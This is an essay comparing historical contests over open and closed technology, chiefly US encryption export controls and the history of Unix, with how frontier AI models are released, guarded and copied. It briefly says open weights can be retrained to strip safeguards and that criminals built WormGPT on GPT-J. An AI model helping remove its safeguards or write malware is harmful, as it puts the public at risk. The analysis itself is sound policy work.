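# Past contests between open and closed technology, and what they predict for frontier AI

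## What counts as an open or a closed regime

A regime is the set of rules, licences, laws and habits that settle who may see, use, change or make a technology. It is open if outsiders can do these things without permission, and closed if an owner or a state decides who can. Governments and companies have often tried to keep a technology to themselves while other people worked to spread it. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, and the nuclear powers still classify their weapon designs. Researchers, however, published the protocols that became the internet, and volunteers gave away Linux, a computer operating system. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now divided in a similar way. Some let anyone download their models, and others sell access to models that they keep on their own computers.

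Few technologies are entirely open or entirely closed, and the iPhone is a mixture. Apple built the phone's kernel, the low-level program that runs its most basic functions, partly from public work, including a kernel developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2017 the company posted source code for the version that runs on phone chips. *Apple releases ARM kernel source code* (Engadget, 2017) points out that Apple did not release the interface, the developers' frameworks or the apps, so anyone building a rival phone system would have to write most of it from scratch.

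Above the kernel, the iPhone is firmly closed. In most of the world, every app must come from Apple's App Store and pass automated checks and a human review. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* names one exception, the European Union, where the Digital Markets Act requires the company to admit other sellers, so the same phone is more open there. Apple also requires all code that runs on the phone to be signed with a certificate that Apple issues, as *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains. A programmer can read the kernel and fix a flaw in a private copy, but therefore has no permitted way to run that copy on an ordinary iPhone.

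The kernel and the app store are layers of one technology, and each layer can be open or closed on its own. Android, the rival phone system, divides its open and closed layers differently. AI has more layers than a phone. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, count eight: computing hardware, training data, source code, the model's weights, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, operating records and controls, the applications on top, and the people who do the work. They trace the habit of calling a whole system "open" to the history of software, where source code mattered so much that officials judged openness by it in procurement, antitrust and liability. They worry that treating openness as a single switch invites lawmakers to turn it off, and makes a ban on openness look like an ordinary policy choice. They concede that source code was not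 the only thing that mattered in software, since hardware lock-in and proprietary file formats also kept customers from changing suppliers.

Owners choose which layers to open, seldom out of charity. The open layer is often a complement, a product whose low price helps another product sell. A firm that makes servers gains when operating systems are free, so it may pay its own staff to write one. The closed layer is often a chokepoint, something scarce that users need and a controller can withhold, as Apple can withhold its certificate. Network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, explain why a telephone standard or an app store that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, whether or not it was the better design.

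### Four things that can be open

Even within one layer, "open" can mean several different permissions. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) sorts 98 concepts of openness into three themes (interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness) and treats inspecting a thing, reusing it, passing it on and helping to make it as separate matters. Four distinctions are enough for a comparison that runs from telephones to bombs.

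A technology's design information is open when outsiders can learn how it works. That alone does not give them the right to use or change it. Under a patent, for example, the inventor publishes the design but for up to twenty years may forbid everyone else to use it.

Copyright by default reserves the rights to use and change a program to its creator, and a licence grants some of those rights to others. Nobel and colleagues describe a range of licences. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, let anyone change a program, provided that anything they build from it and distribute carries the same licence. Permissive licences (MIT, BSD, Apache) require little more than credit, which makes them attractive to companies that want to use the code in a paid product. Source-available licences let people read the code but forbid some uses, such as selling it. The education company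 Instructure uses two licences, offering a copyleft edition to everyone and a paid edition with more features.

Being able to see how a technology works does not give outsiders a say in its development. A company can publish every line of a program and refuse every outside suggestion about the next version. Paris and colleagues observe that a closed organisation can likewise keep control of an AI model it has released. Access to the finished product is separate from both. Anyone with the money can buy an iPhone, but very few people can see how most of it works. Conversely, the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus can be in a public database while the companies that make DNA refuse orders for it.

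### Control by a firm and control by a state

A firm controls a technology through licences and secrecy. A secret holds only until somebody leaks it, steals it or works it out. A rival who arrives at the same design independently needs no licence from the firm, unless the firm holds a patent.

A state can also restrict independent inventors. Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners, and classification makes it a crime to pass on information that the state has declared secret. But these laws bind only people the state can punish, so they do little to stop a competent engineer in another country from developing the same technology.

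Private and public control often work together. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), private film studios used a federal copyright statute to get a court order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. Nobel and colleagues cite the case, along with the restrictions on encryption, to show that governments used to target narrow categories of code. Outlawing open source software in general was never a serious prospect, although the US Defense Department did consider banning it from its own work until a report it commissioned from the MITRE Corporation advised against a ban in 2003.

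### How developers make, run and release an AI model

A current AI model is a very large network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. In training, developers show the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the model makes a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the model, or inference, means applying the finished weights to a new question, and each answer costs very little compared with training.

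Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because the developer has withheld the training data and training code. Meta, for instance, released its Llama models under restrictive licence terms and with only the code needed to run them. A closed developer keeps the weights on its own computers and often sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model and receive its answers.

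Developers can still copy part of a model's ability through an API by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This costs much less than building the ability again and requires only the teacher's outputs.

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of release. They count the top four rows below as closed.

| Level of release | What an outsider can do | What the developer keeps |
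|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Weights, code, data and control of the app |
| API | Send requests from other programs | Weights, code, data and the power to cut a customer off |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model with further training, on the developer's terms | The same |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Usually the training data and training code |
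| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and repeat the training | The power to forbid some uses |
| Fully open | Use, alter and share all of it for any purpose | A say over its own next version |

Google's Flamingo is classed as fully closed, Anthropic's Claude 4 as available through an API, Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, as open except for limits on use.

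An arrangement that emerged in 2026 fits none of the seven rows well. The state controlled access to a finished model through the firm that held the weights. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do, and released it to the public on July 9. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier directive that asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities.

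### What it means to prevail

People on both sides of these contests often measure different things when they say that openness or control won. Three measures help separate their claims. The first is the share of the world's servers, phones or messages that depend on the open version of a given layer. The second is whether the controller lifted the restriction, an event that usually has a date and a document. The third is whether the restricted ability reached the people the controller meant to exclude, whatever the law said at the time.

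The checks can produce opposite results for the same technology. A government may keep a rule long after foreigners have the technology it restricts, or lift a rule on a design that few people then adopt.

For AI, the last check can be measured by the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates vary. Nobel and colleagues cite an average of three months from the research institute Epoch AI, while Bengio and colleagues, drawing on the same institute's data, put the lag at roughly a year. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for hacking ability alone, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). ("Frontier" means the most capable models at a given time.) Six months is long enough to repair a good deal of vulnerable software but far too short to build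 a lasting military advantage, so whether a lag of that length counts as holding a technology or losing it depends on what the controller wanted the time for.

### Five questions for every case

The contests differ so much in subject matter that simply retelling them would make each look unique. Asking the same five questions about each one makes it possible to compare them.

1. What could the controller hold: information, an artefact, a service or a material? Information is a text or a file, and copying it leaves the original where it was. An artefact is a manufactured thing, such as a chip, that a customs officer can count. A service lasts only as long as the provider goes on providing it. A material such as enriched uranium is slow to produce, and hard to produce unnoticed. Many technologies involve more than one of these.

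2. What did copying cost, and what did independent reproduction cost? The two can be wildly different. Copying a model's weights takes a download and some storage, while training an equal model from nothing takes a fortune. Where the gap is that wide, theft becomes the obvious route. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

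3. Did suppliers exist beyond the controller's reach? One capable foreign company, or one university willing to publish, can be enough to turn a restriction into a handicap for the people who obey it.

4. Who gained from openness, and who paid for it? With open-weight models the gains go to researchers who could never afford the training, to developers who adapt a model to a neglected language, and to users who want sensitive data to stay on their own machines. The developer pays for the training. An arrangement like that lasts only while the developer has a reason to keep paying, and a complement is the usual reason.

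5. Whom did the spread harm, and could anyone undo a release? Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The provider of an API, by contrast, can correct a fault for every customer at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing advanced models in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment.

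Many analysts prefer to measure the harm in that last question as marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This is fair to the developer of any single model, who should not be blamed for an ability that was already public. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a long series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together produce a large increase that no one assessed as a whole.

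## Encryption and United States export controls, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A method of encryption is close to pure information, and a good one can fit on a few printed pages, so it is hard for a government to keep to itself. Until the 1970s, the United States largely succeeded in doing so. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, dominated the field, and the government classified the most advanced techniques. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress requested after the export rules had become a public dispute, begins its history with this period.

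### Public keys and the munitions list

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Until then the two parties had to share a key beforehand, often by courier. The method starts from a prime number p and a smaller number g, both public. One person picks a secret number a and sends the remainder left after dividing gᵃ by p. The other picks a secret b and sends the remainder for gᵇ. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by p. Both get the remainder for gᵃᵇ, which serves as their key, without sending it.

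If p is 23, g is 5 and the secrets are 6 and 15, the two people send 8 and 19, and both end up with 2. An eavesdropper has to work back from the 8 to the 6. Anyone can do that by trial and error when p is 23, but nobody knew a practical way to do it when p had hundreds of digits. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which relies on a different problem. Its public key contains the product of two large primes, and an attacker has to find the primes.

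Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found both methods a few years earlier. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, when the academic versions were already in use worldwide.

American law treated encryption as a weapon. The State Department's munitions list covered any device or program that could keep information secret, as well as technical data about it, and before 1983 every export of a cryptographic product required its own licence. It was unclear whether a scientific paper counted as an export. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' society that published much cryptography research that it might be breaking the law. The researchers took legal advice and continued publishing.

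The government relaxed the rules in steps. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for handling money, and products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering moved to lighter Commerce Department rules. The most important step for ordinary software came in 1992, when officials agreed with the Software Publishers Association that companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which are strings of 40 ones and zeros. The programs had to use one of two named ciphers, and any public-key encryption was limited to 512-bit keys.

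### PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. A bill before the Senate urged communications companies to ensure that the government could read messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have strong encryption before it passed. PGP encrypted each message with a conventional cipher and a short random key, then used RSA, which was slower, to deliver the key. Zimmermann gave the program away, and an acquaintance posted it on the internet and on bulletin boards. People abroad soon had copies, and volunteers in New Zealand and the Netherlands, outside the reach of American law, helped to write the next major version.

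In 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him and gave no reason. At a public briefing that November, a member of the audience complained of the State Department's "GROSS FAILURE" to prosecute and added that PGP was "out there" (Decius, 1996, *NRC crypto breifing*). Both points were accurate, and because PGP was already available, a conviction would have achieved little beyond deterring other programmers.

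Zimmermann's supporters also used a gap in the export rules, which covered software on a disk or a network but not printed matter. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners read easily. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that officials had by then reserved a right to restrict print that a scanner could easily read.

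### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried another approach, a plan to offer the public strong encryption that the government could decrypt. The Clipper chip, meant for telephones, used a classified cipher called Skipjack with 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies each held half of it in escrow. When a call began, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained that call's key encrypted under the chip's built-in key. Police with a court order could obtain both halves of the built-in key, recover the call's key and listen.

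A receiving chip worked only if the access field appeared genuine, which it checked partly with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could defeat the check by guessing. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 will pass. Blaze could test one in a few hundredths of a second, so he could expect to find a forgery in roughly 40 minutes. The two chips would then communicate normally, but the police would recover only nonsense. The delay made the attack impractical for most telephone calls but mattered much less for stored files or email. The design was secret, and the flaw had been missed without public review.

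Clipper had worse problems than Blaze's attack. Nobody had to buy it, and foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone to which the American government held a key. Users could also encrypt a message with another product before it reached the chip. The National Research Council pointed out that this would defeat even a law against encryption without escrow, since millions of people already used such products and could download more from foreign sites. Its panel opposed promoting escrow aggressively, as Tech Monitor reported, though it saw some value in pilot projects.

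### Why a fixed key length decayed

The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. On average, an attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to recover a 40-bit key that protected an order form sent to Netscape, the leading browser company. The search took eight days and covered slightly more than half of the keys. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. The National Research Council, which describes both cases, could find no technical reason why the government had chosen 40 bits and suspected a political compromise.

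The MIT computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, it would have taken some 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used by the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government published for civilian use in 1977. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, found a DES key in about 56 hours with a machine it had built from custom chips for under $250,000. The machine tested around 90 billion keys a second and, by luck, found the right one after trying only a quarter of the possible keys.

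| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at the MIT computer's speed | Full search at the EFF machine's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (1992 export limit) | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 2,700 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits (1995 export proposal, with escrow) | 18 quintillion | 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits (Clipper) | 1.2 septillion | 46 billion years | 430,000 years |

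The table does not account for differences in how long each cipher takes to test a key. RC4, which the MIT student attacked, needs more preparation for each new key than DES does in hardware. Even allowing for that, the EFF machine tested some 36,000 times as many keys per dollar. Most of this gain, made in two and a half years, came from replacing a general-purpose computer with dedicated chips. Ordinary progress in computing weakens a key limit by about one bit every year and a half to two years, but a determined attacker can get far ahead of that pace. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day.

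Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes about as much effort as encrypting with a 40-bit one, so the limit did not make encryption easier for users. Its only purpose was to let the NSA break messages that, its designers must have hoped, no one else could. Only a narrow range of key lengths could do this. If the agency had a million times the student's computing power, it could break keys 20 bits longer in the same eight days, because 2²⁰ is about a million. But reading a million messages in those eight days would use up that whole advantage, so the keys would have to be short enough for a student to break one in the same time.

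Even if officials had raised the export limit every year, industry would still have been ahead of them. The National Research Council noted that the rules had not changed significantly between 1992 and 1996, which was enough time for several generations of software.

### The Commerce Department, Bernstein and Junger

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which licenses goods with both civilian and military uses. For two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for escrow. Programmers gained less, because the usual exemptions for public software and academic research did not apply to encryption software. Posting it on a website that foreigners could reach now counted as an export unless the poster took precautions to keep them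 out.

Daniel Bernstein had by then been in court for nearly two years. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a short encryption program that turned any one-way hash function into a cipher. Such functions reduce any input to a short value from which nobody can practically recover the original. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that this distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed an arms licence to publish the source code, his English instructions and, until it changed its mind in 1995, his academic paper.

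Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the State Department's licensing system was unconstitutional. In August 1997 she ruled against the Commerce Department's version too. The Ninth Circuit upheld her on May 6, 1999 by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. The majority held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It found them unlawful because they combined direct application to scientific expression, boundless discretion for officials and a lack of safeguards. The only test for a licence was whether it was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. An application could wait indefinitely once officials had referred it to the President, and no judge could review a refusal.

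The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly operate a computer. The majority replied that people write source code to be read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into machine instructions, called object code. They took no position on whether object code is speech, and stressed that not all software is expressive. They also noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the nation, which is the usual test for censoring in advance. Judge Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a tool for building an encryption machine, and argued that most people who download it want the machine and are not interested in the ideas. He would have rejected the challenge to the rules as a whole, but allowed that Bernstein might have a valid complaint about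 his own treatment.

On September 30, 1999, the appeals court voted to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew its earlier opinion in an order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never took place. The government changed its rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein continued to argue that the new rules were too strict. According to the Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case history in a database of civil-rights litigation, Patel ruled against him in 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he could not show the kind of injury that a court can remedy.

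Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce officials told him he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form if it contained the controlled programs. The trial judge sided with the government, holding that encryption source code was too functional to count as protected speech. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

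The judges held that source code is protected and that a court should weigh its function when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that the rules would reduce them. The judges did not strike down the export rules. Because the rules had just changed, they sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones.

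*Junger* is still good law as an appeals court ruling that source code is speech, but no appeals court ruling still in force holds that the encryption controls were unconstitutional. The distinction matters when these cases are cited in the newer dispute over whether AI weights are speech.

The January 2000 rule let companies sell retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code after notifying the government of the code's address. Some sales to foreign governments still required licences, and embargoes on a few countries remained. This was close to the fourth recommendation in the text that Gilmore (1996) circulated in *NRC Cryptography Report*, which was to relax the controls progressively without eliminating them.

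### What the controls delayed

The government had serious reasons for controlling encryption exports. A State Department official told the court in *Bernstein* that foreign forces had used encryption on battlefields, ships and submarines, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too. Senior intelligence officials did not expect to stop the spread of encryption, but the National Research Council concluded that they wanted to slow it and to use the licensing process to learn about commercial products and influence them.

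By that standard the controls worked for a while. The Council judged that they had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of all sales in information technology, their products were easier to use than foreign ones, and few foreign companies offered encryption inside ordinary programs. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. By the end of March, Trusted Information Systems, a security company that opposed the controls, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. The two findings are compatible because a foreigner could easily get a separate encryption program but could not easily buy a word processor or an email program that encrypted by default, and most people never install the separate program.

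The rules' share of the delay is harder to establish. The Council pointed out that few Americans used encryption either, although no law limited what they could use at home, so indifference to security must explain part of the pattern. The major powers designed their own ciphers, so the controls did not restrict their encryption. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say what the NSA learned from messages that would have been unreadable without the controls.

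The controls harmed people they were not aimed at. Many American companies sold one version everywhere and weakened it to satisfy the export rules, so their American customers got the weaker product. Kerberos, a program for proving a user's identity over a network, could also encrypt the connection. The rules exempted products that only checked identity, but as far as the Council knew, nobody had obtained a formal decision on whether a version of Kerberos without the secrecy features would qualify. Most sites that distributed the program removed all of its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, which also disabled the identity checks. In China, intruders copied documents and computer files at one multinational's customer support offices. Encryption would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so it did not qualify for the exemption for American-controlled firms.

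### Why the government gave way

Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, lists encryption with Unix source code and copied music as things that people tried and failed to control, and expects the same for AI model weights. Free copying explains why nobody could contain PGP. It explains less about why most of the world's email still travelled unencrypted in the nine years after its release, when anyone could get the program. The National Research Council correctly found that export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge. Copying made the controls useless against motivated people, but it did not by itself force the government to lift them for mass-market products.

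In 1996, competition from foreign encryption suppliers was still mostly a prospect. The Council worried that customers abroad would accept weak encryption only as long as American software was better in other ways, and that a foreign industry, once established, would be permanently beyond American influence. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted about 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The argument about foreign competition had grown stronger every year, and it persuaded some officials who cared mainly about intelligence, because they could at least observe a world that bought its encryption from American companies.

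The lawsuits probably explain the 2000 rule's treatment of public source code and some of the government's haste. The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling and before the court withdrew it, and the exemption for public source code matches what Bernstein was asking for. But the government had been loosening export controls since 1992, and the trial court in *Junger* had sided with it in 1998. The 2000 rule also freed finished retail products, which no court had held to be speech.

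Copying and foreign competition had made the export controls less useful each year, but online commerce did the most to loosen them, because it made them expensive. When the government first exempted banks, they were almost the only customers for encryption. By the late 1990s every online shop needed it too, and the distinction between a financial message and an ordinary one no longer made sense. Companies that had once ignored encryption policy now lobbied alongside civil-liberties groups.

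### FREAK and Logjam

Weak encryption remained in use after the rules that produced it had ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the site chooses one. In the 1990s programmers added weak "export-grade" methods to the list so that American and foreign versions of the software could work together. Nobody needed these methods after 2000, but removing old code can break old customers' systems, and many websites kept accepting them.

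In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could change the browser's request to specify export-grade RSA. The site would reply with a 512-bit key, and a programming error led several major browsers to accept it even though they had not requested it. Factoring a 512-bit number took about 300 computers several months in 1999, but by 2015 it took around seven hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many websites reused the same weak key for long periods, so factoring one key could expose many connections. More than a third of the sites with valid security certificates were vulnerable.

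Logjam followed in May, this time exploiting a flaw in the protocol itself. It let an attacker downgrade a connection to 512-bit Diffie–Hellman, the 1976 key-exchange method with a prime too small to be secure. Most of the computation needed to break it depends only on the prime, and most vulnerable sites used one of a few primes. After a week of computation for each common prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

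Programmers who kept obsolete code for 15 years are partly to blame, as are browser makers for their bugs. But the code existed only because of the export rules, and the victims included Americans, whose encryption the government had never meant to weaken.

### Open standards and withheld attacks

The government chose the successor to DES through an open competition. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets federal technical standards, invited anyone in the world to submit designs for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked others to try to break them. It received 15 complete candidates, held public conferences on the attacks, and in October 2000 chose the work of two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Three years later the NSA approved AES for top-secret information. The National Research Council had argued for this openness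 in 1996 because secret algorithms prevent open testing and so lose the public's confidence. Everything except the keys can be published because the security does not depend on hiding it.

In 2016 NIST began a similar competition for ciphers that would resist quantum computers, since a large enough one could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman. Inviting public attack worked as intended in 2022, when two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of review, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

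AI systems can now find cryptographic attacks too. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a signature scheme then under evaluation by NIST, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES. The work on HAWK took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them harmed nobody. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for this ability to appear in public, while the world is still choosing its new ciphers.

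A discovery four months later did concern systems in use. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards, and said that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some current cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the notice, along with advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (a relative of Diffie–Hellman) was affected. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The statement described no immediate threat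 to the public, and scheduled both companies' own switch to the new standards for the first half of 2027.

Withholding an attack is meant to give users time to replace their encryption, whereas the policy of the 1990s kept a means of defence from ordinary users. Software researchers do the same when they report a flaw to the manufacturer and wait for the repair before publishing, but here millions of organisations have to make the repair. The delay helps only if they use it, and it cannot protect messages that have already been recorded. The NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted traffic now to read later.

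It is also unclear how long the secret will last. Rivals can learn from the announcements that weaknesses exist, that they are in the mathematics, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them. GCHQ revealed much less about its discoveries in the 1970s. Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

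Outsiders also cannot check the work, so for the December findings the public has to rely on the word of the two companies and of officials in Washington and London. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, but a subtler speed-up may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing.

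Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping customers develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A company can do this only if it has not released the model's weights.

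## Operating systems: Unix, Linux, Windows and Android

An operating system is the program that runs a computer's hardware and supports its other programs. Like encryption software, it costs almost nothing to copy. But the contest over operating systems was mostly between companies, because no government tried to stop them from spreading as the United States did with strong ciphers. The American government did accidentally weaken one company's control over its operating system, through an action taken more than a decade before that system existed.

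In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, for monopolising trade. They settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accepted. AT&T kept its factories but had to stay in the telephone business and license its patents. It had to license its existing patents for free, even those unrelated to telephones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, an economic study of the decree.

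### Why Unix began half open

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, began writing Unix in 1969, mainly for their own use. They presented it at a conference in 1973, and universities soon asked for copies. People who were there disagree about why AT&T provided them. Cole, an early user, says in the memoir *Unix* that the decree obliged the company to license the system to anyone who asked.

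Otis Wilson, who managed Unix licensing at AT&T, gives a different account in *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* (1985). He points out that the decree did not mention software, so the company was neither required to license it nor barred from selling it. Getting a firm answer would have meant reopening the case with the Justice Department, which few people at AT&T wanted. The company therefore licensed software under the decree's procedures and told users at every opportunity that it was not in the software business: "As is, no support, payment in advance!" Wilson was selling Unix for AT&T by the time he wrote this, and had some reason to present the sharing as a choice. But EFF's *Unix and Adversarial Interoperability* (2020) also attributes the policy to the judgement of AT&T's lawyers, so fear of the decree seems to have been enough to bring it about.

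Universities paid little for Unix. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* shows that a Dutch university that signed a licence in December 1974 paid no royalty, only a $150 administrative fee. Its staff and students could read and change the source code, but they could not disclose the code or even the "methods and concepts" in it to outsiders, although Thompson and Ritchie had already published the concepts in a journal. Organisations other than universities paid $20,000, according to a 1975 network document cited in TUHS's *Western Electric "Research Unix" License Contacts*.

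Unix was open only to licensees. Cole recalls that a university would post a photocopy of its signed licence to another university, after which the two exchanged code freely. Universities had to help one another because AT&T refused to help them. Berkeley installed Unix in January 1974. When the computer kept crashing, Thompson had a student put the telephone receiver into a modem so that he could examine the fault from New Jersey.

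The secrecy rules did not fully contain the code, even at the start. In 1977 John Lions, who taught operating systems in Australia, produced a booklet that printed all 9,073 lines of the Unix kernel with a commentary of equal length. It was on sale for about a year, and Spinellis reports in *A Repository of Unix History and Evolution* that photocopies of photocopies then circulated for nearly two decades, until the owners of the code allowed publication.

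### AT&T closes Unix

AT&T began tightening its control of Unix before its break-up. The 1979 licence for the Seventh Edition was stricter than the one under which Lions had taught. Later releases came from a commercial group at AT&T, and the Bell Labs researchers could no longer collect and pass on other people's improvements.

Berkeley took over that job. Programmers elsewhere sent in their changes, and the good ones became part of the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD (Salon, 2000). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the work. Its contractors used many makes of computer and could not easily share programs. *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999), by one of the system's main developers, explains that DARPA did not want to depend on a single manufacturer, so it settled on one operating system and chose Unix because it ran on different machines.

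In August 1982 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia replaced the 1956 terms with a new settlement, the *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982). AT&T gave up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984 and could now sell computers and software. In January 1983, a year before the break-up, it launched Unix System V as a commercial product, with training and technical support. The basic university price rose from $400 in September 1983 to $800 for the new release five months later, and a university that wanted to run its own administration on Unix had to pay another $16,000. Service improved for business customers. Wilson's department cut the average wait for a licence from four weeks to one, and companies could at last get help when the system failed.

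By then dozens of manufacturers were selling their own versions, some derived from System V and others from BSD. Berkeley issued more than 1,000 site licences for its 1983 release, 4.2BSD, in 18 months, and most Unix manufacturers shipped it because System V lacked networking and had a slower file system. System V gained these features over the next few years, and most manufacturers then went back to it.

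In late 1987 AT&T announced that it had bought a large stake in Sun Microsystems, a leading maker of Unix workstations, and that Sun would get preferential treatment as AT&T developed new software. This alarmed other manufacturers, and in May 1988 IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and others founded the Open Software Foundation to write a Unix that would need no AT&T licence. AT&T and Sun responded by forming their own consortium, Unix International. Because other companies complained that Sun would always see the code first, Unix International announced that its members could test early copies of the next System V, AT&T's version of Unix. Each consortium signed up about 200 members, according to *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015), but neither produced a Unix that everyone used. AT&T sold the Unix business to Novell, a networking company, in 1993, and Unix International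 disbanded.

### The lawsuit over BSD

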